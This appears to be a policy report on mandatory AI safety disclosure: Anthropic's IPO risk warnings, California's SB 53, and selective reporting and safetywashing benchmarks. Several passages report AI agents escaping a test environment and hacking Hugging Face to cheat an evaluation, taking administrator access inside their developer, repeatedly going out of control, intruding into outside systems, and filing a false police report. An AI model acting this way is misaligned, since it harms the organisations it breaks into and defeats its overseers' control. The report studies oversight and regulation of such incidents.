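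The difference doesn't prove that Anthropic is more honest. An intrusion by a model during testing is more likely to be material to Anthropic than to a conglomerate such as Alphabet. Anthropic was also introducing itself to new investors, whereas Alphabet was updating people who already owned its shares.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a closer comparison because it has also published a prospectus. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If Mills is right, SpaceX gave no comparable warning about xAI's models a few months earlier, under the same liability rules. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which could explain some of the difference, but the contrast would still suggest that the law alone didn't make Anthropic write its warnings.

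OpenAI may provide the best comparison. Its lawyers were already working on a listing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the Anthropic filing as a precedent for later offerings. Lawyers often borrow risk factors from earlier filings and could easily copy Anthropic's existential warning, but an account of OpenAI's own incidents, including the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, would have to come from its engineers. If OpenAI's prospectus repeats the warning but omits the incidents, the warning will have become boilerplate.

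### Candor or legal protection

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about technology that may become harder to control. That view has good support. Chincholikar and Chawla found that listed companies almost never describe specific AI incidents in their filings. Anthropic, however, described four intrusions that had no obvious effect on its revenue. A company interested only in selling shares would also have preferred not to say that it may be losing its ability to measure alignment.

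Mowshowitz reads the same document almost the opposite way. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look as normal as possible. He also says such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but thinks the important parts still deserve attention.

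These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with what he expects from people who believe AI might kill everyone. Anthropic can be more candid than its competitors and still less candid with investors than its chief executive is in interviews.

Some of the wording looks designed for court. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", ABC News reports. Acknowledging past circumvention avoids the mistake alleged against Alphabet and Facebook, but investors can't learn from this wording how often it had happened. Long warnings also keep some legal value without the statutory safe harbor, because under the courts' older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can defeat a claim over a forecast.

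Anthropic warned investors that its public statements on AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". It also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

The litigation warning points to a weakness in the purely legal explanation. Admitting that safeguards have failed protects Anthropic from shareholders, who can't easily claim that the company hid the problem, but it could also help someone injured by a model show that Anthropic knew of the danger. A lawyer trying to reduce every kind of liability would therefore not necessarily disclose more. Requiring every developer to make the same admissions wouldn't remove this legal risk, but the more open developers would no longer bear it alone.

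### Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticized the prospectus on different grounds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). He accepts that it covers catastrophic risk, lost jobs and rogue agents, but objects that it presents each harm only as a possible cost to Anthropic. Under double materiality, harm to everyone else would also count in its own right.

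Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products could do to other people. In it, Anthropic would explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

Delaware law already provides a basis for something similar. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware requires such companies to report on this at least every two years. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than its results.

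Delaware's requirement is weak, though. The company need only give the report to its shareholders. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so someone whose data a model exposed can't use it to sue. To sue a listed company, shareholders must together own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

A legislator would need to sort through Chakravorti's evidence before using it. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he created with Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity. His examples include people in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic content. He doesn't attribute either case to Anthropic. A single company can't reasonably account for all the harm a technology does, so a mandatory statement would have to be limited to the developer's own models and suppliers.

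He also argues that shareholders may eventually bear these costs. Where that is likely and the sums are large, the ordinary materiality test already requires disclosure. A Public Risk Statement would add most where the company will probably never bear the costs.

In an entry on the four intrusions, for example, Anthropic could state how many organizations its models had entered, how many people's data they had reached, how long the victims went without being told, and how much it had paid toward repairs. Its voluntary reports already include much of the information on the organizations entered and the delays in telling victims. Unlike a general statement about AI and society, these are figures an official could check against records.

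### What investors, customers and Anthropic did next

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company sold them at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The offering broke the record set by SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, CBS News reported. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

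Investors already knew most of what the risk section contained, and it appeared together with the company's financial results, so nobody can separate the effects of the two on the price. The price might have been even higher without the warnings, so it doesn't show that investors ignored them.

Share prices could hardly react to the risk of human extinction. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it does, shares in Anthropic and shares in a supermarket chain become equally worthless, so that risk gives the investor no reason to prefer the supermarket. Buying a few shares or declining to buy them won't noticeably change the 10% either. Investors have a reason to price smaller disasters that would hurt Anthropic but not the supermarket chain, and a disclosure rule that relies on share prices should concentrate on those.

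Customers' reactions are harder to judge. Anthropic's figures for large customers run only to September 30, before the prospectus was public. Its next few quarterly reports will show whether sales fell, but a fall could also be due to price, quality or Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

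Anthropic made its best-documented changes before it filed the prospectus. By early September it had added tests for the behavior seen in the intrusions, introduced closer monitoring, and set requirements for outside testing partners. It had also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate for at least eight weeks with wide access to records and staff. These changes followed the incidents, which Anthropic had found because of OpenAI's disclosure, so they can't be attributed to the prospectus.

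The November amendment offers a better test because, if Anthropic crosses its threshold for AI-accelerated research, investors and regulators can compare what it does next with what its Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

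## Laws that make frontier developers publish safety plans

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers, whether or not they are publicly traded, to publish a safety plan and follow it. The law is the closest thing so far to a test of mandatory AI safety disclosure. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

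### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) bases a company's duties on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions but sold little could train an equally capable model with far fewer obligations. According to the law's findings, smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

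A "catastrophic risk" is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. Like double materiality, this definition counts harm to the public in its own right.

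A large developer has four main reporting duties:

- **Framework.** It must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
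- **Release reports.** When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under the framework, their results and the part outsiders played in them.
- **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- **Incidents.** It must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police.

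SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The law protects some employees who report dangers, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies.

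Customers and rivals will see only some of this information. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. This lowers the risk that a warning reveals a developer's progress to its rivals, but it also stops developers from comparing themselves with one another. Such comparisons seem to have driven many of the emissions cuts at American factories.

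The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Developers must follow the plans they write, but the law allows those plans to be modest.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's law has served as a model for other states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the laws of New York and Illinois, which also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

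| Law | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public framework and release reports; confidential incident reports within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, but incident reports within 72 hours and up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted by October 2026 |
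| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the model and report serious incidents; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Safety framework and a report on each model, both sent to the EU's AI Office | Published July 2025 |

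The EU Act goes furthest. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it requires the developer to reduce that risk as well as describe it. European officials can therefore object that a plan is inadequate, while Californian officials can mostly object only if it is missing, incomplete, misleading or not followed. But the EU requires developers to publish less. Those that follow the code send their full documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where doing so helps to control the risks.

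### Why the Hugging Face hack didn't count

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

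OpenAI had no duty to report any of this under SB 53. The state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four parts, and the right-hand column shows how each seems to apply:

| Type of incident in SB 53 | The Hugging Face hack |
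|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | No; the damage was far below the threshold |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

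Three of the four types require that someone has already been harmed. This fits poorly with the legislature's reason for requiring incident reports, which was to keep the authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The fourth type covers a near miss, but a developer can dispute almost every part of its definition, including whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deception.

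Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, says that Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted autonomously without a user's request, or because important controls failed. The hack seems to fit both descriptions. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not "demonstrably" raise that risk, since the bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

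OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after a hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would fill an important gap, because OpenAI learned of the hack from Hugging Face days later, so even a strict reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have started late.

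But the proposed definition is narrow. The attorney general alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. The definition would exclude that incident because the target wasn't an outside organization. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an incident in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The definition would exclude that one too, because the agent didn't need to defeat any security to send the report. An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller competitors may find them harder to afford.

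### The missing risk tiers

The first serious dispute over whether a developer had followed its own framework also involved OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger. Each tier has its own safeguards.

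OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It publishes a technical report, called a system card, with each release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for these models. That leaves 12 ratings missing, one for each of the four dangers in each of the three releases. The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times.

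OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. It had also given Astra the highest cyber risk rating under the older policy, "critical", so it was not hiding the model's abilities.

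This reply is much stronger on cyber risk than on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI can't point to an equivalent result under another name. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a release report to summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk made under the framework, and the law's definition of such risk includes loss of control. The definition doesn't include harmful manipulation, so the case for a violation is weaker there. No court has ruled on any of this.

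The Midas Project had already complained in February about a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability "high", and the group said the Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A developer could not have used this defense if it had written the rule more clearly.

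### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but the caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims as well as dangerous testing, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. This is close to the conduct that SB 53 was written to punish. But the older laws have practical advantages. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53's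 own remedy is a fine. Penalties for unfair competition are capped at $2,500 each, but they can add up if a court counts each misled customer separately.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson added that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. During the investigation, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a count that SB 53 doesn't require developers to report.

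Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, but four groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, have instead used the unfair competition law to seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The fines would be small even if the state won them. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for three violations, or $12 million for 12 violations if a court counted each missing tier separately. A missing tier is easy to detect, but even a certain fine of $12 million would be less than the $40 million that safety work cost in the earlier hypothetical. SB 53 must therefore rely mainly on embarrassment and the risk of further lawsuits.

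### Whether the promises became vaguer

If a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and promises to publish each model's risk tier for four dangers. It has made 16 promises that anyone can check, while a rival that promises to "consider relevant risks as appropriate" has made none. SB 53 limits this incentive by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but it leaves the amount of detail largely to the developer.

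OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies give a first, rough test:

| Developer | Before SB 53 took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025): tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks, with "high" and "critical" thresholds | Keeps that policy and adds the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), with four dangers and three tiers |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025): would pause training or hold back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025): written for SB 53 | Rewrites the Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) without the firm promise to pause |

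OpenAI's legal framework is broader than the policy it already had. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a danger in April 2025, saying it would handle that risk through other policies, but the legal framework brought it back a year later as harmful manipulation. This change probably came from the EU code of practice, because the framework covers the same four dangers that the code tells developers to assess, and SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation. At least on paper, regulation led OpenAI to promise more, and in a form specific enough for outsiders to notice when the ratings were missing.

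OpenAI also weakened its policy in April 2025, five months before California's SB 53 became law, so the law can't explain that change. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly.

Anthropic's rewrite fits the worry better, at least in its timing. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally when safeguards lagged behind capabilities. It replaced this commitment with regular reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called goals and not hard commitments. Readers may learn more from these reports than from the old policy, but Anthropic can miss its goals without breaking a commitment.

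Anthropic gave several reasons. It said tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and governments had not acted as it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". None of these reasons concerns liability under SB 53. A company worried about liability might not say so, but competition is enough of an explanation, and Anthropic had already written a separate document for the law.

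Developers' use of separate documents may matter more than vague wording. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has said it will use a separate framework to comply with SB 53. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between its two policies. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a document it doesn't regard as legally binding and put only what the law requires in the other. If it later breaks one of those promises, the attorney general would first have to show that the voluntary policy counts as part of the legal framework, or that the developer misled people about following it.

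A state could close this gap by treating every published policy on catastrophic risk as part of the framework. But that would also give developers a reason to make their voluntary policies vaguer or stop publishing them. Requiring some minimum commitments by law would be safer, since a developer couldn't escape them by rewording its policies.

### Credit, criticism and changes in conduct

Supporters saw SB 53 as a first step toward transparency, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since used it as a model.

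The fullest case for SB 53 is in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It argues that governments face a dilemma, because acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks what they say. The group had close ties to the subject: one contributor has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

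The paper says that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This is a large concession, because the law was intended to produce evidence but did not cover the most important AI incident of its first year. The state learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents only by investigating.

Critics want the law to regulate what developers do. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and for agencies that can set minimum standards. It also objects that SB 53 is hard to update because an agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the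 technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft would have required outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*.

The state government has moved a long way toward the critics' position. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) still described SB 53 as having set "baseline requirements" for safe AI. By November 18, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state was recommending that it set those baselines itself. The recommendations would widen incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The legislature has not yet acted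 on them.

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, and OpenAI's covers more dangers than its existing policy. It is much harder to find a decision that either company made differently because of the law. The missing tiers are the most direct evidence on this question. If the new framework had changed how OpenAI assessed loss of control, the next three system cards should have shown some trace of that assessment, but Forlini found none.

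OpenAI did change its conduct in another way, by pausing some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. It also said that its new safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These steps followed the attack on Hugging Face and a warning threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published two years before SB 53 passed. The law may have made that threshold riskier to ignore, but OpenAI said it paused the work because of the danger itself.

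The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports from January 2027, without company names. The summary could be almost empty under the current definition of an incident, even though one developer has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

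## Complying on paper, and the checks against it

California's SB 53 defines incidents narrowly, which leaves a gap that legislators could close by rewriting the definition. Companies can also create gaps by choosing what to report, how to measure it, what to test and which legal entity does the work. Officials can look for signs of each of these choices, though some are faint.

### Reporting the milder harms

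A company can publish accurate figures for its minor harms and leave out the serious ones. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this practice among 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used estimates by Trucost, an environmental research firm, of the pollution and resource use each company caused and what the damage cost society. Their score was:

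selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of total damage those indicators represent

In their example, a railroad causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the damage, so the railroad's score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published figures for only its most damaging pollutants would have a negative score.

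The companies that did the most environmental damage were the least selective. A company whose damage was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.10 lower on selectivity, nearly half a standard deviation. The difference was larger in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel conclude that heavy polluters expect scrutiny and fear being caught. The journal version, published in 2016 with Zhou as a third author, has the same main result.

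Part of that result may come from the measure itself. A steelmaker that publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions scores well because those emissions cause most of its damage. Campaigners were already pressing heavy emitters for that figure. A company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as one that discloses everything, but excluding companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the findings. Average scores were slightly negative, so the typical company was not hiding its worst figures in this way.

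Nobody has priced the harms of AI as Trucost priced pollution, so an official can't calculate this score for a developer. A simpler method is to compare the dangers listed in a developer's safety framework with the results in its release reports. Outsiders used this method to find that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests making a model's safety documentation consistent with its usage policy and license. For example, if the license forbids medical use, a reader could ask for the results of the medical tests.

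Developers can also publish a result too late to matter. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 1,493 results from developers' own evaluations. Developers reported 87% of these at release, but the later reports tended to be fuller. OpenAI, for instance, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. There were few later reports, so the finding that they were fuller is preliminary.

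The matching check is a list of required results, set before anyone knows what the results will be. For each danger, the developer would have to give a result, write "not tested", or state that it had sent the result to the regulator in confidence. The list also has to define its terms. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticizes reports that rate a model "above human average" without specifying which humans.

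A complete form can still describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for scoring how completely developers document their evaluations, warns that developers may pass off a high completeness score as proof of good testing.

### Safety scores that measure ability

Developers often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A larger model may score better on a safety benchmark just because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens:

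1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that best separated the models. This combination, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

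The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the third and fourth, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table shows some of the 2024 results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

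| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

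By comparison, pairs of ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no safety work, and report progress on ETHICS and TruthfulQA while the model learned more about weapons. Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for using a set of questions about social bias as a safety measure. The people who wrote the questions had meant them as a comprehension test for comparison, and the scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

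The benefit can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients. But the score gives no evidence that the developer did anything for safety, and a rule meant to change conduct needs that evidence. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

Later work has both supported and complicated these figures, which come from models that are now obsolete. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a safety test need not simply reward size.

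Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the link between safety scores and capability depends on how a benchmark is scored. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. Overall accuracy, weighted equally between safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test. Accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16, a figure that had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine models. That change is a reason not to rely heavily on correlations from small groups, including the 26 models of 2024.

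R-Judge's headline score also had a serious flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 real models.

Safety rankings can differ from one benchmark to another. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and last at recognizing safe records in R-Judge. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because, as a small model, it couldn't finish the tasks. A developer that picks its benchmark after seeing the results could make the same model look very safe or very unsafe.

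A rule could make developers name their benchmarks before testing and use the same ones each year. It could also require them to report each score alongside the same model's score without safeguards, so readers can see what the safeguards added. Developers should also report how severe the failures were. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to pass or fail and ignored severity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that few of the 40 agent benchmarks it covered weighted failures by severity.

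### Not testing

A developer that never runs a test has no result to report. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical, that a test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $60 million to admit. Testing then costs the developer $20 million on average ($2m + 0.3 × $60m). If it doesn't test, it pays only if the flaw exists and later causes an accident. If the flaw has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident, not testing costs $1.5 million on average (0.3 × 0.05 × $100m). A duty to report only *known* flaws therefore makes not testing $18.5 million cheaper on average.

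Deliberate ignorance is hard to prove because it leaves few documents. Recent incidents show how much developers can miss. Anthropic found three intrusions by its models within a day of starting to look, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Neither case shows that a company chose not to know. Officials could check reports for dangers listed without a test, or for a claim of "no evidence of misuse" from a company that reviewed 1% of its logs.

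California's law addresses this only weakly. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 described developers' duty as explaining "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A developer that said it didn't assess them would at least face public embarrassment. But developers keep a lot of discretion over how much they test and who does it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations. The developer had promised outside testing of its safeguards only if it decided that a release warranted it and good testers were available.

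A legally required minimum set of tests would remove the saving from not testing. In this example, a penalty of more than $18.5 million for skipping the test would do the same. The law could also hold a developer responsible for dangers that legislators can't list in advance but that a reasonable search would have found.

### Going quiet or leaving the rule's reach

Some companies keep their environmental goals but stop advertising them, a practice called "greenhushing". In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. South Pole sells services to such companies, and its survey doesn't establish that fear of criticism was the reason. A quiet company may still be cutting its emissions, but customers and rivals can't compare it with other companies.

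An AI developer could respond to lawsuits over its safety promises by deleting the promises. An official can detect this by comparing this year's documents with last year's, and a rule could require the developer to list every commitment it had dropped and explain why. SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes to a safety framework, but it may not cover promises in blog posts or voluntary policies.

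A company can also stop reporting altogether. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) studied American companies that stopped filing with the SEC while their shares continued to trade. The number jumped after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made reporting more demanding. Many were in distress or wanted to save money, but some seem to have stopped filing so that their controlling insiders would face less scrutiny. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced the move, so investors apparently saw it as bad news.

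Large AI developers need too much capital to copy those small companies easily, though they can stay private for years. They could also move work to an entity outside the law, much as some American power companies shifted emissions to plants that didn't have to report. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting a company on paper. This provision would be less effective if a large company paid an independent start-up with little revenue to train a model and then licensed the result. A rule covering anyone who funds or controls a large training run could prevent this.

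Developers can also avoid disclosure duties by delaying or withholding models where those duties apply. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by Lidiard and colleagues, notes that developers have sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all. Disclosure duties are only one possible reason, since privacy and competition law also apply there.

### Whether assurance makes reports more accurate

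Assurance means that an outside party checks the reported information. Sustainability reports usually come with *limited* assurance, in which the checker states that it saw nothing to suggest a material error. *Reasonable* assurance, the standard for financial statements, requires much more testing and a positive opinion that the information is right. A reader who sees only the word "assured" can easily confuse the two.

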